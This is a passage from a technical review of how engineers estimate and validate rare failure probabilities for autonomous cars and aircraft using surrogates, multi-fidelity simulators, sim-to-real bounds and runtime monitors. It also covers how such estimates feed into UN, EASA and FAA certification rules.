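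Those results come from a version the researchers preferred to the weighted estimate in step 6, which was consistently too low on one of the test functions. The preferred version calculates the failure probability on the surrogate and then adds a correction, the weighted average difference between the simulator's outcomes and the surrogate's predictions. They describe this version as unbiased too.

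However, the correction uses the same runs the surrogate was fitted to. A Gaussian process fitted to a deterministic simulator normally reproduces those runs exactly, so the predicted and true outcomes agree and the correction is close to zero. The corrected estimate is then almost the same as the surrogate's own failure probability, and its error is unmeasured, as in the runway study. The good results show that the surrogate was accurate on these smooth test functions, but they give little evidence of whether the correction would help with an inaccurate surrogate. Engineers could fix this by keeping some runs out of the fit and using only those for the correction.

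### Combining cheap and costly simulators

Often engineers already have a cheaper simulator, such as one that skips the camera images or updates the vehicle's motion less often. Multi-fidelity methods use it to reduce the number of costly runs. A common approach models the costly simulator's output as

costly output = cheap output + difference

and fits one Gaussian process to the cheap output and another to the difference. Cheap runs show the general shape of the result, and a smaller number of costly runs show how to correct it.

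Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, measured the saving in computation when simulating a car that reacts to another vehicle cutting in ahead of it. The inputs were the gap between the vehicles and its rate of change, with probabilities taken from 414,770 recorded cut-ins. They counted an accident whenever the gap fell below a set limit, which happened in 0.15 per cent of cases. The high-fidelity simulator updated the car's motion every 0.2 seconds, and each run counted as one unit of computation. The low-fidelity simulators used longer time steps and proportionally less computation.

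At every stage, the method chose the combination of next case and simulator that it expected to reduce uncertainty most per unit of computation. The last column shows the amount of computation at which about 70 per cent of repeated trials came within 10 per cent of the true accident rate.

| Time step of the cheap simulator | Accident rate from the cheap simulator alone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
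| No cheap simulator | | 82 units |
| 0.5 seconds | 8% too low | 42 units |
| 1 second | 19% too low | 38 units |
| 2 seconds | 25% too low | 39 units |
| 5 seconds | 217% too high | More than 60 units |

A fast simulator whose results were off by a quarter still halved the computation needed, because its errors followed a pattern that a few runs of the slow simulator could reveal. The least accurate fast simulator predicted accidents in a whole region where there were none, and its early runs gave the surrogate misleading data. The conditions were favourable, since the fast and slow simulators used the same simple driving formula and differed only in their time steps.

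Two independently built simulators can disagree much more. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran the same scenarios in detailed simulators and in simpler ones that left out realistic sensors and physics. The two kinds of simulator gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 per cent for another. Nearly all of this agreement was on safe scenarios, and the car failed in both simulators in only 1.7 per cent of cases.

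In one study, researchers trained a classifier to predict where a fast and a slow simulator would agree, and ran the slow one only where the classifier predicted that they might not. Their search found 2.1 times as many failures as a search with the slow simulator alone, with 31 per cent fewer slow runs. But when they reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20 per cent failed in the slow one in one case study and 16 per cent in another. A search that misses some failures is still useful because it finds many other real ones, but counting the missed failures as safe could make a probability estimate much too low.

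The safest approach is to use low-compute simulations only to decide where to run high-compute ones. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, did this at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. They started with 44,911 recorded stretches of driving, each condensed by a neural network into 12 numbers. The high-compute test simulated 32 ways the traffic might continue, and the low-compute test used only five of them. The researchers set the threshold for a near-accident so that 1 per cent of the recordings would count as one.

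They fitted a Gaussian process with a budget equal to 50 full tests, then used its predictions as the proposal distribution for about 2,200 more. Every outcome in the final estimate came from a full test, so errors in the surrogate could make the estimate less precise but could not bias it. The standard error was about 9 per cent of the true rate, compared with about 21 per cent, by the usual formula, for the same number of random tests. However, the method chooses among existing recordings, so it cannot measure failures much rarer than one in 44,911.

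The quicker tests helped mainly with finding failures. When the researchers fitted the surrogate to both quicker and full tests, the final sample contained 51 per cent of the near-accidents in the recordings, compared with 39 per cent for full tests alone. The standard error of the estimated rate fell only from 9.8 to 9.2 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

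## Whether a simulated failure probability holds in the real world

The methods described so far estimate how often a system fails in a simulator, but a certification authority needs to know how often it will fail in service. The two rates can differ for four reasons.

| Source of error | Example for a landing system | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | Ten failures in the sample, when a 10% error takes about 100 | More runs, or better-chosen ones |
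| A wrong operational model | Fog in 1% of simulated landings and 3% of real ones | Records of real operations |
| An inaccurate simulator | Simulated fog that hides less of the runway than real fog does | Physical tests and better models |
| A hazard nobody modelled | A truck on the runway, when every simulated runway is empty | Hazard analysis and incident reports |

More runs reduce only the sampling error in the top row, which is normally the only error a confidence interval covers. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, likewise notes that repeating simulations does not remove systematic modelling errors.

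Suppose engineers simulate 100 million landings and see 100 crashes. Their estimate is 10⁻⁶ per landing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. But they left out trucks on the runway, which cause a crash in one real landing in 100,000. The two kinds of crash almost never coincide, so the true probability is close to their sum:

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The true failure probability is 11 times the estimate. If the engineers simulate 10 billion landings instead, the interval narrows to between 0.98 and 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, but the true value is still 11 times the estimate. They would be slow to discover the mistake in service, because it takes about 300,000 real landings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such crash.

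Errors can also cancel out. If a system fails twice as often in simulated fog as in real fog, but fog is half as common in the simulation, the estimate is still correct, and fixing only one of the two errors makes it worse.

### Validating a simulator for a purpose

No simulator matches reality exactly, so engineers have to decide which differences matter for their purpose. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish between using a simulator to find failures, compare software versions, pass or fail a system, and estimate risk. A simulator that produces some unrealistic failures may still be good enough for finding failures, because engineers can examine each one. But to estimate a probability, failures have to occur in the simulator at the same rate as in the real world.

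The easiest comparison is between sensor outputs. Engineers simulate a place where a real camera has recorded images and check whether the two sets of images match, or whether the perception software finds the same objects in both. This needs only recordings, but it doesn't show whether a mismatch affects the driving. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which transfers a driving program from simulation to a real car, gives a bound on that effect:

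average difference in the program's output ≤ L × ε

Here ε is the average mismatch between what the program receives in simulation and in reality, and L is the most its output can change per unit of mismatch. If L is 2 and ε is 0.05, the outputs differ by at most 0.1 on average. But the difference could be 10 in one image out of 100 and zero in the rest. Failures tend to come from such exceptional images, so a small average difference is weak evidence about failures.

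Engineers can also compare the whole system's behaviour by running the same software through the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on a test track. A fixed recording is not enough because a vehicle's actions affect what its sensors detect next. A car that brakes slightly late in the simulator gets closer to the obstacle, receives different images and may then steer differently.

For a failure probability, the most direct check is whether the same tests fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that better images may leave a system's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a test close to the braking limit. They recommend reporting all four combinations of simulated and physical outcomes, as in this invented set of 1,000 paired tests:

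| | Fails in reality | Safe in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the simulator | 20 | 10 |
| Safe in the simulator | 10 | 960 |

The simulator missed a third of the real failures, but its ten false alarms offset them, so the failure rate is 3 per cent both in simulation and in reality. Comparing the two rates would not reveal these errors. If the developers fixed the causes of all 30 simulated failures, the simulated rate would fall to zero while the real rate would still be 1 per cent. A simulator that gives the right rate for one version of the software can therefore greatly underestimate the rate for the next.

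### What researchers have measured

Much of the research on the gap between simulation and reality does not measure its effect on test results. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues selected from 4,195 publications, 76 per cent tried to reduce the gap, but improving a simulator does not show that it is good enough. Eighty-nine of the studies tested no driving system, so they could not establish whether a discrepancy would turn a pass into a failure. Seventy-six studies used full-size vehicles.

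The review groups the measurements into four kinds: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used more than one kind, and only three used all four. In 188 studies, the researchers reported no public code, data or other test material, which makes their results hard for others to check.

According to the review, failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to a physical vehicle. Agreement between two simulators doesn't prove that either is right, since both may contain the same mistake.

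*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* uses made-up figures to show how engineers could measure the gap between simulated and real failure rates. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, a rate of 3.4 per cent. The engineers want 95 per cent confidence that the simulated and real rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points. Their first simulator fails this test. An improved one produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9 per cent. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.9, so the engineers can be 95 per cent confident, though only just, that the road rate is less than 2 points above the simulated one.

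They then run the improved simulator 50,000 times and get 1,415 near misses, a rate of 2.83 per cent with a standard error of only 0.07 percentage points. But the real rate may be 2 points higher, which puts the upper bound at about 5 per cent. The 500 road scenarios already supported that bound by themselves, so the 50,000 runs, used this way, add almost nothing to the claim about the road.

The paper suggests combining simulated results, road results and prior trust in the simulator in a Bayesian model, which could make better use of the runs. An assessor who is, for example, 95 per cent sure that the road is no more dangerous than the simulator could use the same reasoning as for a vehicle moving to a new city. That trust would have to come from the quality of the physical models and how they were developed. A few hundred road tests cannot establish it for rare failures, because a tolerance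 of 2 percentage points is 20,000 times larger than a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

### Flight-testing the safe points

Moss and colleagues propose flying a representative subset of the simulated cases that are safe to fly, then comparing their runway detector's outputs in flight with its outputs in simulation.

A case can be safe to fly even if the detector misses the runway, because a pilot can land the aircraft while the detector runs in the background. The subset should include many such cases, because 500 images drawn at random from the operational model would contain only about three misses. Flying cases that failed in simulation would show how many of those failures do not occur in real flight. Engineers also have to fly cases where the detector succeeds in simulation, because only these can reveal failures that do not appear in simulation. They need many separate approaches, because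 images from the same approach are not independent.

The most dangerous cases remain untested outside simulation. The simulated glide slopes went up to 7 degrees, compared with the usual 3, and Moss and colleagues show one simulated approach that they consider potentially dangerous to fly. Simulators are probably also least accurate in such conditions, because engineers build them using photographs and flight records that come mostly from ordinary flights.

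How much a simulator's errors matter depends on where the failures occur. For example, a simulator could match test flights wherever it is safe to fly but understate failures tenfold everywhere else.

| Share of the estimated failure probability at points that are safe to fly | True failure probability compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 5.5 times |
| 10% | 9.1 times |

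A detector that sometimes misses a runway in good weather may be near the top of the table. A complete landing system that crashes once in a million landings is probably near the bottom, since most of its crashes would happen in conditions no test pilot should fly in.

Some tests make part of a dangerous scenario physical. Feng and colleagues drove a real car among virtual traffic, so the steering and braking were real but collisions caused no damage. The other drivers were still simulated, so the test could not show whether real drivers would behave the same way. Small model cars with real cameras and motors can crash cheaply, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that this does not show that the results transfer to full-size vehicles.

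### Adding the simulator's error to the bound

As with a surrogate model, a simulator's estimate of the failure probability is too low by the probability of a missed failure (a case that is safe in the simulator but fails in reality) minus the probability of a false alarm. If engineers cannot remove this error, they can widen the bound on the failure probability to allow for it. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) reviews several ways to do this. Some researchers assume a limit on how much worse reality can be and derive the bound from simulated results alone. Others measure the difference in paired trials, for example by having a robot move the same box from the same starting position in simulation and in reality.

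In the invented set of 1,000 paired tests, missed failures and false alarms each make up 1 per cent, so the estimated correction is zero, with a standard error of 0.45 percentage points. If the engineers add this correction to the result of a million simulated runs, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,450 physical tests, so using the simulator saves them about 450 physical tests.

Large simulation errors do little harm if they are consistent, as is also true when engineers combine low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulators. If every simulated aircraft lands exactly 3 metres short of where the real one would, engineers can add 3 metres.

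Paired pass-or-fail tests, which compare physical landings with simulations of them, are a weak check on a simulator when failures are rare. If the simulator misses no failures in 1,000 paired landings, the probability of a missed failure could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, by the rule of three at 95 per cent confidence. That is 3,000 times a simulated failure probability of 10⁻⁶. Lowering this upper bound to 10⁻⁶ would take 3 million physical landings, as many as it would take to demonstrate the claimed failure probability without a simulator.

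Engineers can get more out of each pair by comparing robustness, the measured margin to failure. Let r be the robustness in the simulator and R the robustness in reality, with failure at zero or below. For any allowance Δ,

P(R ≤ 0) ≤ P(r ≤ Δ) + P(r − R > Δ)

If a system fails in the real world, either its simulated run also came within a margin Δ of failing or the simulator was too optimistic by more than Δ. In practice, engineers therefore bound the real failure probability by counting every simulated near miss within Δ as a failure and adding the probability that Δ was too small.

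The landing system that failed when its height sensor read more than 9.5 metres too high shows how much this can matter. The sensor's errors had a standard deviation of 2 metres.

| Allowance for simulator error, Δ | P(r ≤ Δ) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 metres | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 metre | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 metres | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Allowing 1 metre for simulator error raises the bound about tenfold, and engineers must then add the probability that the simulator is off by more than that. Suppose that in 100 paired flights the difference between simulated and real margins averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If the differences are normally distributed, the probability of one above 1 metre is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which barely affects the result. If they follow a logistic distribution, the probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and accounts for most of the result. Engineers can't tell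 from 100 flights which distribution is right, and if all the flights took place in good weather, neither may apply in a storm.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) aims to bound the gap between the simulator and the real system across the entire range of states, not only at the tested points. For each state x and control input u, it calculates a bound γ(x, u) on the difference in each state variable, such as height or speed. The guarantee holds with a stated confidence, which the paper calculates by adding up the chances that the bound on each variable is wrong and subtracting the total from 1. With ten variables and a 0.5 per cent chance of error in each, the overall confidence is at least 95 per cent.

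A bound of this kind could supply Δ, but deriving a failure probability from γ requires further analysis, because the gap applies to one step of the motion and errors can accumulate. If a simulator is too optimistic by 1 centimetre in each of 200 steps, it is off by 2 metres at the end, and the bound in the table is then 88 times the simulated probability. The guarantee also applies only to an average over random disturbances, so an unusual gust could still push the real aircraft further from the simulated path than expected from γ.

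### What the UN rules require

Because the UN rules on automated driving accept simulation as evidence, they also have to address simulator credibility, meaning whether there is enough evidence to trust a simulator for a given decision. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, describes what the draft asked of manufacturers. London works for rFpro, a company that sells simulation software, so he has an interest in strict requirements. By his account, a manufacturer must:

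- describe its simulation toolchains, the linked programs and models that produce its virtual tests, and state what each is suitable for;
- document their limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty;
- estimate their numerical errors;
- review the validation tests and explain any difference between simulated and real results.

Numerical error comes from how a computer carries out a calculation, and it can occur even when the underlying model is correct. Gong and colleagues' simulators that needed less compute had errors of this kind because they used long time steps.

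An amendment proposed on 10 June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain separately, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This is sensible because a simulator that reproduces braking well may render rain poorly.

The draft set no minimum accuracy for simulations. London reports that the quality of a simulation must be proportionate to the risk, and thinks the drafters avoided a threshold because toolchains are hard to compare. An industry group is working on standard measures of simulation quality. Until it succeeds, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the same simulator is good enough.

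According to draft guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor might check the evidence by varying the starting conditions, parameter ranges or environmental assumptions of the manufacturer's tests, then comparing the results with the original ones or with how the system should behave. These variations can go to the edge of the operational design domain or beyond it, but they must be compatible with the toolchain's limitations. They could reveal that a manufacturer reported only scenarios in which its system does well.

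An assessor who varies the tests is much less likely to discover that a simulator is inaccurate if they use the manufacturer's toolchain. If the toolchain simulates fog that is too thin, the fog will also be too thin in the assessor's tests. A physical test would be a better check, but a European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) allows the assessor's confirmatory tests to be virtual, provided they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Another proposal in the same series names ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for the competence of testing laboratories, as relevant to judging a laboratory, but does not require manufacturers or outside testers to be accredited.

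The UN working party on automated vehicles sent a revised version of the guidance forward in September 2026, and it may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A separate workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones across UN vehicle rules left open how to define levels of credibility and how to treat uncertainties and safety margins, among other issues, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A manufacturer may therefore have to disclose that its simulator overestimates clearances by up to a metre before there is an agreed rule for how much that error should raise its failure probability.

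## How failure estimates enter the approval of aircraft systems

A certification authority approves the whole aircraft, so engineers have to convert a component's failure probability into the probability of a hazard to that aircraft. Each step adds assumptions, even if the simulator used for the original estimate is accurate. For example, the runway detector that Moss and colleagues tested has an estimated miss probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³. This is 58,000 times the FAA's limit for a hazardous failure condition, but an aircraft that uses the detector could still be safe.

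### From one image to one landing

The figure of 5.8 × 10⁻³ applies to a single image, so it is not yet a probability per landing or per flight hour.

The operational model also weights distances differently from a real approach. It puts about 68 per cent of the weight on the last nautical mile before the runway and about 0.3 per cent on the fourth mile out, whereas an aircraft flying a four-mile approach at constant speed takes a quarter of its images in each mile. If the detector misses distant runways more often, its miss rate over the whole approach will be higher than 5.8 × 10⁻³. Engineers can recalculate the rate without new simulations because the surrogate model already predicts the outcome at every angle and distance.

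Suppose the recalculated rate is the same, and the camera takes ten images a second during the last minute. The detector then misses the runway in about 3.5 of the 600 images on an average landing. A single miss does no harm if the software can carry on from the last known position, so assume that a landing becomes dangerous only after ten misses in a row. If p is the miss rate and c is the probability that one miss follows another, the average number of dangerous runs of misses per landing is about

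600 × p(1 − c) × c⁹

Here p(1 − c) is the chance that a run begins at a given image, and c⁹ is the chance that it continues for at least nine more.

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Landings with ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.0058 (misses are independent) | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 1 in 300 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 8 |
| 1 (a miss lasts for the whole landing) | 1 in 170 |

In the third row, dangerous landings are about 20 times as common as misses in single images, because a run of misses can begin at any of 600 points in each landing. The single-image rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate per landing. To find the rate per landing, engineers have to simulate whole approaches and count the runs of misses.

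### What the fallback must achieve

Losing sight of the runway endangers the aircraft only if the fallback also fails. The fallback might be satellite navigation, or a climb away from the runway for another attempt. The probability of a hazard is

P(hazard) = P(miss) × P(fallback fails | miss)

Take the last row of the table, in which the detector misses the runway throughout a landing with probability 5.8 × 10⁻³, and an illustrative limit of 10⁻⁷ per landing. The fallback may then fail in at most

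10⁻⁷ ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵

of the landings on which the detector misses the runway, or about one in 58,000. If the third row is correct instead, the fallback may fail only about once in 1.3 million such landings.

The fallback has to be this reliable when the detector has already failed, which is a stricter requirement than being reliable on average. Suppose the fallback fails on one landing in 100,000 overall. If its failures are independent of the detector's, both fail on 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ of landings, which meets the limit. If half of the fallback's failures happen on landings where the detector also misses the runway, both fail on 5 × 10⁻⁶ of landings, 50 times the limit. The limit allows at most 1 per cent of the fallback's failures to coincide with the detector's misses, and 0.58 per cent would coincide even if the failures were independent. Very few can therefore result from a common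 cause, such as a shared power supply, or fog that hides the runway from both the camera and a pilot who takes over.

By the rule of three, showing this directly takes about 174,000 landings in which the detector misses the runway and the fallback works every time. Random testing would need 30 million landings to produce that many misses. Engineers can instead start each run in conditions where they know the detector fails, provided they sample those conditions in proportion to how often they occur in service. At 10 seconds each, the 174,000 runs take about 20 days on one machine. The simulator must also reproduce anything that could cause both systems to fail, or the test will make them look independent when they are not.

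### Wrong answers and runtime monitors

The detector estimates the positions of the runway's corners, from which the aircraft is meant to calculate its own position. The 5.8 × 10⁻³ figure excludes cases where the detector misplaces a corner or mistakes a taxiway for the runway. These errors can be more dangerous than a miss. A miss leaves the software without a position, so it can switch to the fallback, but a wrong position does not trigger a switch.

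A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a component's output during operation and switches to the fallback if the output looks wrong. For example, it might compare the position from the camera with one from satellite navigation. Let u be the probability per landing that the detector finds no runway, and e the probability that it gives a dangerously wrong position. The monitor overlooks a wrong position with probability m and raises a false alarm with probability a. If the fallback fails with probability b whenever the aircraft needs it, then

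P(hazard) ≈ em + [u + a + e(1 − m)]b

The first term covers errors that the monitor overlooks. The second covers failures of the fallback, which the aircraft also uses after false alarms.

Suppose u is 0.0058, e is 0.001 and b is 10⁻⁵. If false alarms occur on 1 per cent of landings, the aircraft uses the fallback on 1.7 per cent, and the second term alone is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the limit. Cutting false alarms to 0.1 per cent reduces that term to 7.8 × 10⁻⁸. To stay within the limit, the monitor can then miss at most about one wrong position in 45,000. A monitor that checks the same image for the same features is unlikely to be that good, because whatever caused the detector's error may also cause the monitor to miss it.

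A good monitor makes it less important to know the network's failure probability precisely. If that probability were twice as high, the aircraft would use the fallback more often, but the hazard would not grow a thousandfold. The most demanding claims concern the monitor and the fallback. If neither contains machine learning, developers can use conventional development assurance for both, though they still need evidence that the monitor detects the network's errors.

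### Working backwards to a requirement

Engineers can also start from the limit for the aircraft and calculate how well a component has to perform. If the fallback fails independently on one landing in 100,000, a limit of 10⁻⁷ allows the detector to miss the runway on one landing in 100. The calculation is harder when several properties of a sensor interact. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, studied a camera system that detects other aircraft so that its own aircraft can avoid them. They described it with three numbers: the width of its field of view and two parameters, x₀ and y₀, for how detection becomes less likely with distance. At a distance of r metres, the detection probability is

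y₀(1 − r/x₀)

for r between 200 and 1,000 metres, and zero at other distances. If y₀ is 1 and x₀ is 2,000, the system detects an aircraft 500 metres away with probability 0.75.

The researchers looked for every combination of the three numbers that kept the probability of a near mid-air collision below 0.3 per simulated encounter. Their reference answer came from 3,528 combinations with 10,000 encounters each, or about 35 million encounters in total. Their own method, called smoothing bandits, simulates one encounter at a time:

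1. Choose a combination that looks likely to be safe or that has had few tests.
2. Simulate one encounter and record whether it ended in a near collision.
3. Count part of that result towards similar combinations, and less of it where the failure probability changes quickly.
4. Accept a combination once there is a 95 per cent probability that it meets the limit, and return to step 1.

On a simpler problem, balancing a pendulum, an early version of the method found most of the safe combinations after 500 runs, compared with 4.4 million for the full grid. On both problems, the final version needed fewer runs than the alternatives, and at least 95 per cent of the combinations it accepted were safe.

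The result gives a manufacturer a set of options. For example, a camera with a narrower view might be acceptable if it detects aircraft from further away. But a limit of 0.3 per encounter is far above a certification target. With no failures and no data from neighbouring combinations, accepting a combination takes eight encounters at that limit, but would take about 30 million at a limit of 10⁻⁷. The method would need something like importance sampling to reach such low limits.

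A requirement based only on average detection probability may also fail to account for clustered misses. A camera that misses the aircraft in a random quarter of its images has the same average as one that misses one aircraft in four throughout the encounter, but the second camera gives no warning of a quarter of the aircraft it meets.

### What became of the Xwing application

Moss and colleagues developed their method partly to supplement the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. Xwing, the company behind the aircraft, fitted a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, with an autonomous flight system called Superpilot. According to FlightGlobal, Xwing submitted a certification plan to the FAA in April 2023 as a step toward cargo flights with nobody on board. AIN's *Joby Aviation Acquires Autonomous Flight Pioneer Xwing* (2024) describes Xwing as the first company to formally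 begin FAA certification of a large uncrewed aircraft.

Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, bought Xwing in 2024, before the aircraft had won approval. Joby's converted Caravan, the J208, now uses Xwing's technology. In September 2026, the J208 flew 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina, with several stops. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it taxied, took off, navigated and landed without any control inputs from the safety pilot on board. *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (Joby Aviation, 2026) states that a remote pilot on the ground is legally in command. The announcement refers to an "already-certified airframe" but mentions no approval of the autonomous system.

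Joby Aviation reports more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours. Even if all 400 landings had succeeded without help, they would only show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one landing in 133 fails. The flights show that the system works in ordinary conditions and give engineers real data to compare with their simulator. They do not show how much weight the FAA would give to an estimate like the runway detector's.

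### ACAS X and the risk ratio

Simulated probabilities have more clearly influenced ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that researchers examined with adaptive stress testing. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the FAA as a successor to TCAS, which used rules that engineers had written by hand. For ACAS X, engineers assigned numerical penalties to near collisions, alerts and changes of instruction. A computer then calculated which instruction had the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the results in a large table that the system uses in flight.

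To test the system, the developers used encounter models, which are statistical descriptions of how aircraft come close to one another, built from US radar recordings. Each model first randomly selects general conditions such as altitude and type of airspace, then speeds and climb rates that fit those conditions, and then changes in each aircraft's motion from moment to moment. One model covers aircraft under air traffic control, whose movements are related because a controller may already be separating them. Another covers aircraft that fly independently until their pilots see each other.

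The developers simulated encounters with and without the system and calculated the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) ÷ P(near collision without it)

Here is an invented set of one million encounters:

| | Near collision without the system | No near collision without the system |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision with the system | 1,000 | 200 |
| No near collision with the system | 9,000 | 989,800 |

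The risk ratio is 1,200 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12, so the system reduces near collisions by 88 per cent. The 1,000 near collisions that it fails to prevent contribute 0.10 to the ratio. The other 0.02 comes from the 200 that it causes, for example by telling a pilot to climb into the path of an aircraft that would have passed safely above. Engineers report the two parts separately because a system that causes many near collisions would be hard to accept even if its total ratio were low.

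A risk ratio is easier to estimate reliably than a collision rate per flight hour, which also requires knowing how often encounters happen. If engineers overestimate that frequency threefold, the hourly rate will be three times too high, but the risk ratio will be unaffected. Errors in the mix of encounters do affect the ratio. Suppose it is 0.05 when the other aircraft flies straight and 0.4 when it turns or climbs late. The overall ratio is 0.085 if late manoeuvres account for 10 per cent of the near collisions that would occur without the system, and 0.155 if they account for 30 per cent.

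The developers used these simulations to design the system as well as to assess it. They compared each version with TCAS on collision risk and number of alerts, since pilots may stop trusting a system that warns them too often. When results were poor, they changed the penalties, recalculated the table and repeated the simulations. The standards body RTCA published the resulting standard, DO-385, in 2018 and one for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, in 2020. DO-385 specifies the decision logic itself, and manufacturers must show that their equipment reproduces it. The statistical evidence therefore supports the shared design, while each manufacturer provides development assurance for its own software.

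This approach suits a system that adds protection to an aircraft that already has pilots and, usually, air traffic control. Evidence that the system removes most of the remaining risk is a strong argument for installing it. A landing system that replaces the pilot has no comparable baseline, so the authority also needs to know its absolute failure rate.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to replace the ACAS Xu tables. *MLEAP*, a 2024 study for EASA by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, used this as a test case, with the aim of matching the tables completely. No such table exists for runway images, but here engineers can check the network against the known correct answer for every entry, although it could still behave unexpectedly between entries.

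### Rules for components that learn

The authorities are still writing their rules for machine learning in aircraft. The table shows how each approach treats failure probabilities.

| Approach | Status | Role of a failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Proposal from November 2025 | EASA's summary mentions no required figure |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance from June 2026 | Supporting evidence for the aircraft's safety assessment |
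| ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Limits on errors, but no failure rate for the software |
| FAA issue papers | In use for individual projects | Expected error and confidence, agreed for each project |

EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications are general, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported that a second proposal would apply them to particular fields of aviation. The Concept Paper contains more technical guidance. Its latest draft covers reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA (2026) invited comments on the draft until 12 August. The paper is not binding, but EASA already applies earlier issues to certification projects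 through special conditions.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, in the 2024 issue, EASA asks applicants to measure a model's performance on independent data and provide a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data. The simplest version, the Chernoff bound, is too loose for rare failures. With 10,000 independent test images and 95 per cent confidence, it allows the true error rate to be 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, which is twice the runway detector's estimated miss rate. Other bounds use information about the network or its training, but Galibert and colleagues warn that some of them correlate negatively with performance on new data. They also found no single method that could show whether a data set was complete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based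 Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

EASA therefore asks for numbers about the model, but engineers still have to work out what those numbers imply about hazards to the aircraft. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how their validation evidence is "linked to the safety assessment" and how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data after the system enters service. Such monitoring can reveal that the operational model has become outdated, but it may not prevent the next accident, whereas a runtime monitor might.

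EASA initially excludes learned components at Levels A and B, the levels for software that could contribute to catastrophic or hazardous failure conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that a learned component does not get a lower assurance level merely because it is a small part of a larger system. A fallback or monitor would have to justify a lower level through the safety assessment, which makes evidence of independence especially important. The first approvals will probably be for systems that assist a crew. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway overrun warnings as the likely first use, followed by traffic detection.

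The United Kingdom is taking a similar approach. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, a proposed special condition, finds that the existing certification specifications for small aircraft do not adequately cover machine learning.

The draft industry standard has the same upper limit as EASA's initial policy. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, says the first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers must still assess the hazards to the aircraft, and cannot use the standard if that assessment calls for a level stricter than Level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's target is now the end of December.

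The draft treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It also sets performance thresholds that allow for model errors. These positions are compatible, but together they could mislead a safety engineer. If the requirement allows a detector to miss 1 per cent of runways, a detector that misses 0.58 per cent is correct software. Its misses are still failures at the aircraft level, so the safety assessment has to include the 0.58 per cent even though the software has no recorded fault. The draft applies only to the learned component and the data processing around it, so a runtime monitor without machine learning would fall under existing standards such as DO-178C.

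The FAA, by contrast, agrees on the evidence project by project and records the agreement in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe the company's Recommended Cruise Level function as an early example. It uses a small neural network to suggest efficient altitudes to a pilot, who decides whether to follow them. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA accepted a method of showing compliance. The function is at Level D, where a failure would have minor effects at worst, but the FAA did not treat the network being only one part of the software as a reason to relax its requirements.

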